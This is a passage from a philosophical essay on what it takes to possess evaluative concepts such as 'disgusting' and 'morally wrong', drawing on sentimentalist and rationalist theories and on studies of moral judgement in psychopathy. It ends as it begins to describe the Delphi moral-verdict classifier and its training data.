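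Suppose an operation gave the clerk the capacity to feel disgust. Unlike Marianna, who couldn't tell which splash of paint was red, the clerk might recognise the feeling at once. It would be unpleasant and make the clerk want to get away from the milk, and the clerk already knows that disgust does this. So although the clerk doesn't fully possess the concept *disgusting* before the operation, the clerk may have less left to learn than Marianna did.

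According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tappolet's later work sets a different condition. In 2016 she held that part of possessing evaluative concepts is realising that emotional responses are the standard basis for applying them and justify their use. The clerk could realise this, but the three-year-old, who has never thought about justification, probably does not. Since this is only part of what Tappolet requires, she could exclude the clerk by adding that a thinker must also feel the emotion, but the child would still probably not qualify. Oliver-Skuse's condition handles the child better, because it requires a certain response to disgust but no views about it.

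### Funny, boring and dangerous

*Funny* and *boring* look like good candidates for the same treatment. People don't normally work out from a theory that a joke is funny, and someone who could only predict when others would laugh would seem to be missing something. Yet we can be mistaken about both. Zagzebski points out that we say a thing is boring to someone, as we say it is nauseating to them. But most philosophy professors think that if a student finds Plato boring, either the student has made a mistake or the professor has, by failing to show how interesting Plato is.

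McDowell's doubts about amusement are a possible obstacle in the case of *funny*, because he suggests that perhaps nobody can be amused without already having that concept. We have to learn to tell amusement apart from the other things that make people laugh, and he thinks that learning this may be the same as coming to find things comic. Babies who laugh at peekaboo seem to count against him, unless they feel only delight or surprise. It wouldn't matter much if philosophers could describe amusement only as the feeling that funny things normally produce, since Peacocke introduced red′ in a similar way and the rule against circularity applies only to what we say the thinker thinks.

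*Dangerous* is a worse candidate, although philosophers often pair it with fear. A dangerous thing is roughly one that is likely to do harm, which you can understand without ever having been afraid. An insurance analyst who has never felt fear can find out from accident records which roads are dangerous, and we wouldn't say that the analyst only half understands the word. Frank's way of using his feelings also makes sense here. A climber may trust her fear of a snow slope because her fear has been reliable in the past, and she can check it by testing the snow. *Fearsome*, which Tappolet includes in her list of affective concepts, is more likely to depend on fear as *disgusting* depends on disgust.

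She also notes that *courageous* and *generous* seem to have no close ties to any emotion. An input condition for *courageous* would need an emotion that we feel towards courage in particular, and it isn't clear that there is one. We admire people for their courage, but we also admire them for their wit and their piano playing.

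## The concept morally wrong

Tom's dying friend Iris asks him to burn her diaries unread, and he promises to. A month after the funeral, a publisher offers him £20,000 for the diaries, and he sells them. When Nora hears this, she is angry with Tom and judges that what he did was wrong.

If *wrong* works like *disgusting*, part of having the concept is being inclined to judge things wrong when one is angry. But this inclination may not be what gives Nora the concept. Her judgement also seems to commit her to not doing such things herself, and Tom has violated a principle she accepts about promises. Each suggests a different possession condition.

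### Three possession conditions

The American philosophers Jesse Prinz and Allan Gibbard both tie moral judgement to anger and guilt. In *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), Prinz holds that to think an act wrong is to have a sentiment against it, meaning a lasting disposition to feel certain emotions, such as anger when other people do it and guilt when one does it oneself. He asks us to imagine someone who knows all the philosophical explanations of why killing is wrong, such as that it reduces happiness, but has no feeling against it. Prinz thinks this person does not yet believe that killing is wrong, whereas someone who would feel terrible guilt after killing does believe it, even if they have never thought about the explanations.

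Gibbard's account in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) is closer to neo-sentimentalism. To think that Tom acted wrongly is, roughly, to think that it makes sense for Tom to feel guilty and for other people to be angry with him. This is an affective output condition, so it has the same trouble with young children and Stoics as the output condition for *disgusting*. An input condition, modelled on the one for *disgusting*, would avoid the trouble:

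> According to the *sentimentalist condition*, *wrong* is the unique concept C that a thinker possesses only if she finds it primitively compelling to judge that an act is C when she is angry with someone for doing it or feels guilty for having done it.

Nora meets this condition. So does Tom, if he sees the published diaries in a shop window, feels guilty and at once judges that it was wrong to sell them.

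The condition would be circular if people could feel anger or guilt only when they already thought somebody had done wrong. Gibbard tries to avoid this circularity by describing the two emotions through their biological roles. Anger makes people hostile to someone who has crossed them, and guilt moves the offender to make peace. A toddler seems angry when another child snatches her toy, though she probably has no idea of wrongdoing yet. It is harder to find such a clear case of guilt without that idea.

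The British philosopher Ralph Wedgwood starts from what follows a judgement instead of what leads to it. His account is about concepts we use in deciding what to do, such as *better* and *ought*. If you judge that one course of action is the better one for you to take, you are committed to preferring it, and if you judge that you ought to take it, you are committed to planning to do so. Extended to *wrong*, the account would say:

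> *Practical condition.* *Wrong* is the unique concept C such that a thinker possesses C only if judging that it would be C for her to do something commits her to planning not to do it.

"Committed" means that it would be irrational to make the judgement and not form the plan. Suppose Tom judges that it would be wrong to sign a contract, but signs it out of greed. He still has the concept, though he is irrational by his own standards. If he instead agreed that signing was wrong but thought this had no bearing on what to do, we would suspect that by "wrong" he meant only that other people disapprove. Sinclair also argues that if we identify moral concepts by their role in thought, the most plausible roles include connections to motivational, desire-like states.

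Nora never had the diaries, so she has nothing to plan. But if she knows what it would be for her to be wrong to sell them, the Generality Constraint implies that she can also think that Tom was wrong to sell them.

The practical condition is too broad as it stands. If Tom expected the publisher to double the offer next week, he might judge that he ought not to sign today, and that would commit him to planning not to sign. But signing today would be foolish but not morally wrong. Gibbard can explain the difference, because Tom might be annoyed with himself for signing too soon but would have no reason to feel guilty. Wedgwood's defenders could say instead that a judgement of wrongness commits Tom to a plan that holds whatever he wants, and that he would require anyone else in his place to follow.

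Peacocke's own approach to morality, which he set out in 2004, starts from principles. He does not give *wrong* a pair of clauses like those for *red*, but a condition in his style might be:

According to the *rationalist condition*, *wrong* is the unique concept C such that, to possess C, a thinker must find it compelling, simply from understanding it, that acts of certain basic kinds are C unless something justifies them.

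Causing suffering for no good reason is presumably one of these kinds. Suppose breaking a serious promise for money is another. Nora finds the principle compelling, learns that Tom broke such a promise for money he didn't urgently need, and concludes that he acted wrongly. She may also be angry, but her anger plays no part in her having the concept.

It is hard to say which principles belong in the condition. Nora's brother Paul thinks that acts are wrong only if they make people less happy. Iris can't be unhappy about her diaries now, and thousands of readers will enjoy them, so Paul sees nothing wrong in what Tom did. He and Nora disagree about whether it was wrong, so both must have the concept. The condition therefore can't require anyone to accept the principle about promises.

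We could include only principles that nobody disputes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* observes, few people deny that one ought to do whatever it would be wrong not to do. But a similar principle connects what is rude with what good manners require, so such principles don't distinguish *wrong* from *rude*. Peacocke could reply that the principle about promises still strikes Paul as right, and that Paul overrules it because of his theory, as Ruth overrules the look of a tomato. That may be true, but it is a guess about Paul's psychology.

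Psychologists often use "concept" to mean a body of stored information, so they can avoid choosing between the three conditions. *The Theory-Theory of Moral Concepts*, for instance, argues that some moral concepts may have the structure of a theory, but allows that they may also contain other kinds of knowledge. Peacocke's approach requires us to say which parts of this information a person could lack and still have the concept.

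### Why Peacocke leaves emotion out

Peacocke does not give emotion the role in moral concepts that he gave colour experience in the concept *red*. This is because he thinks we know basic moral principles *a priori*, which means that our justification for them does not come from experience, whereas we find out that tomatoes are red by looking at them. On his view, Nora needs experience to find out what Tom did, but she can know without it that such acts are wrong.

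Peacocke uses this claim against theories on which wrongness depends on our attitudes. If being wrong were a matter of making people like us angry, we could find out that cruelty is wrong only by finding out what makes people angry, which is a question for psychologists. Peacocke thinks it does not help to tie wrongness to people's actual reactions, because we also need experience to know what those reactions are. Some philosophers tie the colour of grass to actual observers in this way. The corresponding theory of colour does not have the same problem, since nobody thinks we know a priori that tomatoes are red.

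Peacocke fits both cases into one general theory. Neta explains in a review of Peacocke's 2004 book, *The Realm of Reason*, that on this theory a person is entitled to a step in thought only if it reliably leads to the truth because of the nature of the thoughts and mental states involved. When Nora judges that the tomato is red, one of those states is a visual experience. Peacocke thinks the content of her thought is enough to entitle her to accept that cruelty is wrong.

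Peacocke does not credit us with a special faculty for detecting moral facts. Wedgwood notes in his review, *Christopher Peacocke's The Realm of Reason* (2007), that Peacocke also does not think moral principles are true just because of what words mean, or that they tell us nothing about the world.

But even if basic moral principles are a priori, people might need emotions to have the concepts in them. We know a priori that nothing can be red and green all over, but on Peacocke's own account, nobody fully possesses the concepts *red* and *green* unless they are disposed to respond to colour experience. In *Feeling values*, Hammond (2019) uses this kind of example to argue that there can be a priori moral principles based on the nature of emotional experience. On his view, emotions present us with values, and we can learn truths that hold without exception by reflecting on what emotions present.

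So Peacocke's argument counts against a theory of what wrongness is. It does not show that the sentimentalist condition is false, but it does make the condition harder to argue for. Without colour experience, Nora would have no sample from which to learn which property red is. But if she can work out that Tom acted wrongly from moral principles and facts about him alone, it is not clear what her anger contributes.

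Neta questions whether any of this has to be a priori. Peacocke thinks it must be possible to know a priori that an experience of a red dot moving across a green background entitles you to judge that there is one. Neta asks why we could not learn this from experience too. There would be a regress, since experience would also have to entitle us to judgements about *that* entitlement, and so on. But he thinks the regress is harmless, because nobody has to form all the beliefs they are entitled to form.

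If Neta is right, a sentimentalist can say that we learn moral principles from experience, including the experience of being angry. Peacocke would then have to rely on examples. Nobody seems to need to consult their feelings to know that pointless cruelty is wrong. But the case of a promise to someone who will never know whether you kept it is less clear, and many people would probably ask themselves how they would feel about breaking it.

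### Johnston on feeling and value

In *The Authority of Affect*, Johnston (2001) gives feeling the role that Peacocke denies it. He argues that there are values in the world and that affect can disclose them to us, as sight discloses colours. He means very specific values, such as a particular way of being charming, which he thinks nobody can know without having been moved by them. He compares them to cherry red, which we need to see to judge much about its nature. His main opponents are projectivists, who think that the world contains no values and that we project our feelings onto it.

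He argues that feelings can do more than push us into action. Suppose he had a powerful urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise, but no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs felt. He might give in to the urge, but he would have no idea why he was doing it. He still would not know why if satisfying the urge were pleasant, or if he were glad to have it.

Johnston contrasts this urge with revulsion at damaging another creature's body, which makes many experienced target shooters flinch and miss when they first aim at an animal. Someone who feels this revulsion does not wonder why they are holding back. He thinks this is because the revulsion presents something as bad, whereas the urge presents nothing as good. He thinks a projectivist has to treat both as mere psychological forces, one prompting action and the other inhibiting it.

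Wedgwood (2001), in *Sensing values?*, replies that Johnston has not shown this, because projectivists, and those who think that values are dispositions to produce feelings, may be able to explain his starting points equally well. A projectivist might say, for example, that the revulsion is connected with much else that the shooter cares about, while the urge to turn doorknobs is connected with nothing else. Johnston anticipates this reply and argues that the urge would still be baffling however many supporting attitudes one added. But each attitude he adds is as isolated as the urge, so it is not clear that this settles the matter.

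Wedgwood also suggests that affect may disclose values without being a way of literally sensing them. The sentimentalist condition requires Nora's anger to lead her to a judgement, and the anger could do that without being a kind of perception.

But Johnston's account supports the condition less than one might expect. Suppose Nora imagines Tom leafing through the diaries for the passages that would fetch the most money. Her revulsion may show her something particularly shabby about what he did that she would otherwise have missed, but that kind of shabbiness is not the same as wrongness. Johnston also sets aside emotions such as anger, because he thinks they typically arise after we have been drawn to something or repelled by it. He treats our considered beliefs about value as summaries of many such reactions, and thinks they should usually overrule any single reaction.

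Johnston even describes a case of moral judgement without feeling. A professor teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time suddenly finds his lecture completely flat. He feels nothing for or against it, but he forces himself to finish because he judges it to be his duty. Johnston does not suggest that the professor has stopped understanding the word "duty".

Johnston does think that belief can't replace feeling for long. A chess master who no longer cares about the game can still see deeply into a position, but he will gradually see less. Similarly, a person who stopped caring about promises might still judge correctly that Tom acted wrongly, but begin to miss subtler betrayals. This would make feeling important for noticing wrongs, but it would not show that the person had lost the concept.

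### How wrong differs from red

If you ask Nora why she thinks the tomato is red, she can only tell you to look at it. If you ask her why Tom's act was wrong, she should be able to mention something about it, such as that he had promised, that Iris trusted him, or that he did it for money. Two balls can also differ only in colour, whereas two acts can't differ only in whether they are wrong. Someone who thought two acts could differ only in that way would seem not to understand the word "wrong".

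This defeats the sentimentalist condition in its present form. Nora's judgement is answerable to the facts about what Tom did, whereas a *primitively* compelling step need not be answerable to anything else. If she learned that Iris had changed her mind and asked Tom to publish the diaries, she would have to withdraw her judgement, even if she were still angry.

The sentimentalist can reply that the same facts can justify or undermine anger. Nora is angry with Tom *because* he broke his promise, and her anger should fade when she learns that Iris released him from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume thought that we often have to reason a good deal before we feel a moral sentiment, so that we see clearly what we are responding to. This reply seems right, but it changes the condition. Anger now only inclines Nora to judge that an act is wrong, and she must be ready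 to give up the judgement if she finds nothing in the act to support it.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has evidence that people can make moral judgements without having reasons for them. In some of his studies, people read a story about harmless incest between siblings and condemned it, but could not say what was wrong with it. He concludes that moral judgements mostly come from gut reactions, and that people usually look for reasons afterwards. Some philosophers doubt this interpretation. The siblings in the story still risk serious emotional consequences, and people may respond to that risk without being able to put it into words. In any case, people who struggle to find a reason seem to accept that there ought to be one.

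Moral judgements are also often about acts that nobody present has witnessed, or that have never happened. Nora only heard about the diaries. She might even have thought at first, like Paul, that nobody can wrong the dead, and changed her mind when a friend pointed out that she would not ignore her grandmother's will. She could reach her verdict this way without ever feeling angry.

This narrows the sentimentalist condition but doesn't defeat it. Nora can also judge that a tomato in a closed box is red, and the concept *red* needs a general clause to cover such cases. Sentimentalists can add that we also have feelings about imagined cases. Johnston, for example, describes a gardener who, before planting anything, pictures cherry laurels beside rhododendrons and is repelled by the garish clash.

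The general clause for *wrong* would have to specify much more than the one for *red*, though. An unseen tomato is red if it has the same colour as the ones we see. An act we have no feelings about is presumably wrong if it resembles, in the relevant respects, the acts that rightly make us angry. But people disagree about which respects are relevant, and they settle it by moral argument. Nora and Paul, for example, disagree about whether a promise to the dead is like a promise to the living.

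Experiments on how far feelings influence moral judgement do not settle whether one must feel emotions to have the concept *morally wrong*. In one study, people hypnotised to feel disgust at particular words judged morally neutral stories more harshly when the stories contained those words. The philosopher Joshua May argues that such effects are small, and that moral judgement is mostly reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) points out that small effects would show at most that emotion is not always sufficient for moral judgement, but it could still be necessary.

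The paper gives another argument that emotion is necessary. Suppose that to think you ought to do something is partly to be motivated to do it. Then moral thought involves dispositions to act, and something must underlie these dispositions, as the microscopic structure of a glass underlies its fragility. The paper argues that emotion is the best candidate. Even a motivational version of the practical condition would then involve emotion indirectly. But porcelain is also fragile, and it has a different structure from glass. Emotion may likewise underlie moral motivation in human beings without being something every thinker needs in order to have the concept *wrong*.

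The concept *disgusting* is linked to disgust, but no single emotion is linked to *wrong* in this way. Nora is angry with Tom, Iris's sister feels contempt for him, and Tom feels guilty, yet all three judge that he did something wrong. Haidt connects cheating with anger and impurity with disgust. Anger is also not always about wrongdoing, since Tom may have been angry with Iris for dying without thinking that she did anything wrong.

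A condition that mentioned only anger would therefore fail, but a sentimentalist can list several emotions. Prinz does this and expects different kinds of wrong to provoke different emotions. The perceptual clause for *red* may need a similar list, if scarlet and brick-coloured things share no single look. The sentimentalist may find it hard to say what unites the emotions on the list except that people feel them towards acts they think wrong. Peacocke's rule against circularity permits a philosopher to say this, as long as Nora does not have to think it.

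The remaining difference is that people broadly agree about who sees colours normally and in what light, but not about who responds normally to broken promises. Everyone at the publisher's office might regard Tom's promise as mere sentiment. Even people who agree about the act feel differently about it. Iris's sister, for example, will be much angrier than a stranger who reads about it in a newspaper.

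Hume noticed that we feel more for people close to us, and thought that we correct for this because we would otherwise constantly contradict one another. In his view, we learn to judge from a common point of view, which leaves out our own interests and our relation to the person. Adam Smith tried to deal with the same problem by imagining an impartial spectator and asking whether that spectator would share the resentment of the people affected. This resembles Pettit's account of colour, in which people who disagree look for something to discount, such as bad light.

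To meet the sentimentalist condition, Nora only needs to trust her anger when she has no reason to distrust it. She doesn't need any idea of a normal observer, so the lack of an agreed one does not defeat the condition. It does not settle what her concept refers to, however. Under Peacocke's rule, the concept refers to the property that makes her judgements correct when things are going well, and people disagree about what "going well" means for anger.

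Prinz accepts that wrongness is relative, so Tom's act may be wrong by Nora's sentiments but not by the publisher's. That does not fit the way people argue. Johnston makes a similar point about beauty, using a tea that causes pleasant hallucinations. If the tea affected only you, you would conclude that it was hallucinogenic for you, not that other people were missing something. But if other people were unmoved by something you found beautiful, you would wonder whether you or they had made a mistake. Nora treats her disagreement with the publisher like the disagreement about beauty. Gibbard can make better sense of this, since on his account she is expressing norms about when to feel anger and guilt, which she also urges on other people.

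### People without anger or guilt

Gibbard's account implies that people with no notion of anger or guilt would have no concept of moral wrongness in his sense. Suppose explorers discover such a people. They make and keep promises. They have a word, "grum", for acts that nobody may do, whatever he wants or might gain. When someone does a grum thing, the others stop trusting him and require him to make amends, but they feel no anger, and he feels no guilt. They argue about whether promises to the dead are binding, and give reasons on both sides. Most of them conclude that what Tom did was grum.

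These people meet the practical condition, and the rationalist one too if they find the right principles compelling. They do not meet the sentimentalist condition, even after we have narrowed it. By Peacocke's test, the concepts grum and wrong differ if someone who fully understood both words could learn something from the thought that what is grum is wrong. Nora might, if she suspected that "grum" was a term from some elaborate game. But nobody can opt out of these people's rules the way a player can leave a game. After living among them for a few years, she would most naturally conclude that they agreed with her about Tom but responded to him differently.

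It is much harder to imagine a people who fully possess the concept *disgusting* but never feel disgust. Like Frank when he checks his disgust, they would have to rely on other people's reactions. The people who say "grum" don't, because they can give reasons for their verdicts and extend them to new cases. This is some evidence that emotion matters less to having the concept *wrong* than to having the concept *disgusting*.

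A sentimentalist could answer that these people do have anger and guilt. They withdraw their trust from wrongdoers and demand amends, and perhaps that is anger without the usual feeling. But then the condition no longer requires a feeling, only that people hold one another to account, which they might do calmly.

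## Moral judgement in people with psychopathy

People with psychopathy make moral judgements while feeling much less guilt and sympathy than most people do. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) describes psychopathy as a combination of traits that include superficial charm, lack of empathy, guiltlessness, dishonesty and poor impulse control. The sentimentalist condition ties the concept *wrong* to anger and guilt. This condition is probably too strong if people with these traits fully possess the concept, but it looks more plausible if they only repeat what other people call wrong.

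### What people with psychopathy feel

Researchers often measure psychopathy with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist. An assessor interviews the person, reads their records and gives up to two points for each of twenty items. Some items concern feelings, such as a lack of remorse, but others concern lying, impulsiveness or a criminal record. So two prisoners can have the same total even though one feels much less than the other.

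The psychologist James Blair thinks the main problem in psychopathy is a weak response to other people's distress. Some animals stop attacking when a rival shows signs of submission, and Blair suggested that humans have a similar mechanism, which makes a victim's distress unpleasant to see and inhibits violence. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* explains that a child who hits another is in effect punished by the victim's tears, and so learns to associate hitting with something bad. People with psychopathy have severe difficulty learning in this way.

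People with psychopathy do feel some emotions. They can enjoy things, get frustrated and lose their tempers, and some of them are anxious. Suppose Leo, a prisoner with a high score on the psychopathy checklist, finds out that his cellmate cheated him at cards. He is furious, and immediately judges that the cheating was wrong. At that moment he meets the sentimentalist condition. But he feels no guilt when he cheats the cellmate, and no anger when somebody cheats a stranger.

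Leo is therefore more like Abby, who had seen blue, green and orange but not red, than like Mary, who has seen no colours in her room. He lacks some emotions but feels anger, so if he turns out to understand "wrong" perfectly well, a sentimentalist can reply that his anger is enough for him to have the concept.

### Would it be OK if the teacher allowed it?

Much of the debate concerns the *moral/conventional task*, which psychologists first used with children. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) describes the version that Blair gave to adults. It has eight short stories about a school. In the four moral stories, a child hits another child, knocks one over, takes someone's bag or smashes the school piano. In the four conventional stories, a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child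 walks out without permission, or a child turns his back on the teacher.

After each story, the participant says whether the act was OK, how bad it was on a scale from one to ten, and why it was bad. The experimenter then asks whether it would be OK if the teacher said anybody could do it. A participant who answers no is treating the act's wrongness as *authority-independent*. Levy (2013) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three generally say a teacher can make it acceptable to talk in class but can't make it acceptable to hit someone.

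In 1995 Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic men and ten other men, all from secure hospitals in England. The psychopathic men tended to say that none of the acts would be OK, whatever the teacher said, so they failed to distinguish hitting from talking in class. Blair's theory might have led one to expect the opposite error, treating both as acts a teacher could permit. The psychopathic men were also less likely than the others to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was bad.

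Blair thought the men insisted that every rule mattered because they wanted to show that they had reformed, in the hope of an earlier release. Levy mentions another possibility, that these men regard all rules as moral. If so, they would draw the line between morality and convention in an unusual place, but it would be odd to say that they had no idea of morality.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and a comparison group from outside prison. They told the participants that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked which ones. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but his IQ did. Levy reports that intelligence explained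 54% of the variance. The researchers concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

The results may differ partly because Blair tested only twenty men. But Levy thinks the new format also changed the question. Blair asked the men for their own opinions. In the new format, a prisoner who knows that half of the acts belong in each pile can work out how most people would sort them. An anthropologist could do the same in a society whose morality she rejects. Knowing the size of the piles also makes the task easier.

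Levy finds support for this in two results. Intelligence helps people notice how others use words, which would explain why IQ mattered so much. And although total scores on the checklist did not predict performance, prisoners who scored higher on its emotional items did worse. Levy suggests that they relied on their own judgement when they could not work out the expected answer.

He may be right, but his explanation is hard to test with these results because he attributes the correct answers to prediction and the mistakes to real judgement. Intelligence also helps people think through moral questions for themselves.

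Dolan and Fullam gave Blair's original stories to 115 teenage boys in secure care or young offenders' institutions in north-west England. When the boys judged the acts under the normal school rules, those with high, medium and low psychopathy scores distinguished moral from conventional acts equally well. When the teacher allowed the acts, the high scorers distinguished them less well than the medium scorers did.

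The high scorers also tended to find both kinds of act more permissible than the low scorers did, whereas Blair's men had been unusually strict. Prison staff could not see the boys' answers, so perhaps the boys had less reason to sound law-abiding. But they were much younger than Blair's men, and the difference could be due to age.

It is also unclear whether the task tests moral understanding. Researchers expected moral rules to be more serious than conventional ones, to be independent of authority and to concern the welfare of victims. Levy points out that rules often have some of these features without the others. Pinching someone hurts them, but it is probably less wrong than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. Boxers can give each other permission to punch. And people who believe that acts are wrong because God forbids them think that all morality depends on an authority,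 yet they surely have the concept of wrongness.

Levy adds that authority-independence is not unique to morality. A teacher can't make a square table round by saying it is, because its shape depends on other facts. Similarly, she can't make hitting acceptable by allowing it, because whether it is wrong depends on things like the pain it causes. On this view, someone who gives unusual answers to the question about the teacher may understand what it means for an act to be wrong but overlook one of the facts that make it wrong.

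### Studies of moral dilemmas

Marshall and her colleagues combined 23 studies of psychopathy and moral judgement, with 4,376 participants in total. None used the moral/conventional task. Some used *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which participants judge, for example, whether someone should push a heavy man off a bridge to stop a train from killing five people. Others used tests based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, in which participants give reasons as well as verdicts. In the best-known example, a man has to decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife.

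The correlation between psychopathy and atypical answers was 0.14, which means that differences in psychopathy accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the overall figure may be too high. Marshall and colleagues take the weak correlation as evidence against a pronounced, general moral deficit.

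The dilemmas have a further weakness for our question. The analysis counted saying that you should push the man as atypical, because most people say that you shouldn't. But Nora's brother Paul, who judges acts only by how happy they make people, would push him, and Paul understands the word "wrong" perfectly well. So even a strong correlation would not have shown that people with psychopathy lack the concept.

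The tests that ask for reasons are more relevant, because Nora should be able to name something about Tom's act that makes it wrong. On these tests the correlation was 0.10 and not statistically significant. On the most widely used one, people with higher psychopathy scores gave somewhat less weight to universal principles and slightly more to personal interests. But participants in that test choose from printed reasons, so someone can do well by recognising a respectable reason.

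Total scores on Hare's checklist may also hide differences between people. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that four parts of the checklist were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways. If one trait makes people more willing to sacrifice someone and another makes them less willing, the two effects can cancel out in the total score.

Differences seem clearer when a judgement depends on what a victim feels. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that psychopathic offenders judged accidental harm to be more permissible than other offenders did. They suggest that the psychopathic offenders did not fully appreciate what the victim goes through. For example, if a cook poisons a guest by accident, there is little reason to condemn him except the harm.

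*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separates physical harm from emotional distress and reports that psychopathy affected judgements about causing distress. The paper argues that earlier studies missed this because the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without much feeling.

These results fit Blair's theory, but they may reflect a poor knowledge of other people rather than a poor grasp of the concept *wrong*. Someone who has hardly ever felt fear may underestimate how bad it is. He would then judge threats too leniently, just as Nora would if she had false beliefs about what Tom did.

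### Do moral judgements need emotions at all?

One psychologist who reviewed the research on disgust, anger, sympathy and guilt advises his colleagues to abandon sentimentalism. He accepts that emotions and moral judgements often occur together, but finds little evidence that emotions directly cause moral judgements or form part of them. People reliably feel emotions only when they judge conduct that affects their own welfare or that of people they value. Several well-known experiments that seemed to support sentimentalism have failed to replicate, or had confounds that could explain their results.

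If Nora can judge that a stranger she reads about in a newspaper acted wrongly while she feels nothing, then the theory that each moral judgement contains an emotion is false.

But sentimentalists have a good answer: having the concept depends on what a person is *disposed* to feel and think. Someone calmly reading the newspaper can still have the lasting disposition that Prinz describes, and the input condition is also about dispositions. Making people feel slightly more disgust for ten minutes, then checking whether they give harsher verdicts, does not test either claim.

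The answer creates a problem for sentimentalists. The longer people keep making sensible moral judgements without feeling anything, the harder it is to see why the disposition to feel is part of the concept and doesn't merely accompany it in most people. Sentimentalists need a case in which people lack both the disposition and, as a result, the understanding. Psychopathy is the obvious place to look, so it matters that the evidence there is so mixed.

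People with psychopathy also differ from others in ways that are not emotional. One who is impulsive and pays little attention to anything except what he wants at the moment may judge badly for that reason. To show that emotional differences explain poor moral judgement, researchers would have to compare people who differ only in their emotions.

### What correct sorting leaves open

The philosopher Victor Kumar concludes that people with psychopathy neither clearly possess nor clearly lack the capacity for moral judgement. He treats moral judgement as a psychological kind that scientists can investigate, as they do memory. On his view, people who judge an act morally wrong typically take its wrongness to be serious, general, objective and independent of authority. People with psychopathy show only part of this pattern, so he describes their capacity as impaired.

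That seems a fair summary of the behaviour, but it does not show that any particular person is in between. A group's average can be middling because every member has a slightly weak grasp of morality, or because most understand it perfectly and a few hardly at all. Kumar's criterion also differs from a condition for having the concept of wrongness, because a person can believe that wrongness depends on God's authority and still know what it is to think an act wrong.

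If Leo sorts every list of acts exactly as Nora does, he may fully possess the concept *wrong*, or he may use it deferentially, as Burge's patient used *arthritis*. He may instead have a different concept. It could be like *grum*, which seems to pick out the same acts as *wrong*. It could also be *what people here condemn whatever the rules say*, in which case he is thinking of a different property, because people sometimes condemn things that are not wrong.

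Aharoni and colleagues showed that many prisoners can sort the cases correctly, which counts against the claim that people with psychopathy are simply blind to morality. But we would need to know what the prisoners were sorting by to tell which concept they used, as with Mary's and Nora's identical piles of tomatoes.

If Leo sorted cases badly, that would not settle the question either. He might misjudge them because he does not notice that other people are suffering, because he is trying to please the parole board, or because he holds an odd moral theory. None of these explanations would lead us to say that he lacked the concept.

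Levy's argument that people with psychopathy lack moral knowledge has a similar gap. He says that knowing that an act is wrong requires at least believing it, and that tracking how others use the word "wrong" is far from enough for belief. He predicts that if people with psychopathy were asked the right questions and had no incentive to make a good impression, they would deny that some moral rules bind them. But a person can deny this and fully understand what he is denying. Ruth does not believe that any tomato is red, yet she has the concept *red*. Leo may likewise know what it would be for an act to be wrong while believing that no act is wrong.

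The practical condition, which ties *wrong* to planning, gives a more definite result here. Under it, Leo may act against his own moral judgements, as Tom did over the contract. Similarly, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that among 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable.

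That fits the view that people with psychopathy understand morality but care less about it. But if Leo sincerely agreed that an act was wrong and thought this had no bearing at all on what he should do, then however well he sorted, he would fail the practical condition.

### Evidence that could separate the possibilities

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study of American workers in which some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. If people high in psychopathy differed only in their understanding of what society accepts, psychopathy should have been related to both kinds of answer in the same way. The results suggested that they differ both in this understanding and in their own standards.

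So the participants were not simply reporting society's verdicts as their own. But they were ordinary workers with varying levels of psychopathy, and Leo might answer differently.

Researchers could also tell Leo, falsely, that nearly everyone disagrees with him about a case. If by "wrong" he means what people condemn, he should change his answer at once, because he will think he predicted their reaction badly. If he uses the word deferentially, he should also be inclined to change his answer, but because he assumes the others know something about the act that he has missed. If he fully possesses the concept, he can keep his answer and explain why, as Nora does when everybody at the publisher's office thinks that Tom did nothing wrong.

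One such answer would prove little, because a person can fully grasp a concept and be timid, or misunderstand it and be stubborn. His arguments about many new cases would be more informative, particularly where there is no majority view to copy.

Asking a person with psychopathy whether cruelty would be wrong if everyone approved of it is less useful than it seems, because a clever mimic would know that people expect him to say yes. Researchers would have to look at what he does when he has nothing to gain by sounding moral. For example, they could see whether new facts about what happened ever lead him to withdraw an accusation that suits him.

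The quarrel over cards would be a good test, since Leo does feel anger there. Suppose he judges that his cellmate acted wrongly, then learns that the cellmate had only misread the rules. If he withdraws the accusation, his judgement depends on facts about the act, as Nora's does. Suppose he then cheats the cellmate in the same way. He may feel no guilt and may not care. But if he can't see why anyone would call this wrong too, when the only difference is who lost the money, then by "wrong" he probably means something closer to *done against me*.

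## A classifier trained on human moral verdicts

Leo may call an act wrong only because he predicts that other people will condemn it. Researchers have built computer programs that do this by design. Such a program is a *reaction predictor*, a system that applies an evaluative word by estimating how people would react or judge. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released an early example, Delphi, in 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report that the public sent it more than four million queries.

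### How Delphi works

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements. Many of the situations came from an advice column and from online forums, including one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Paid workers read about these situations and wrote rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. The researchers reworded many of the rules, negated them or added context, so the 1.7 million judgements are not all independent. The workers were mostly educated white Americans.

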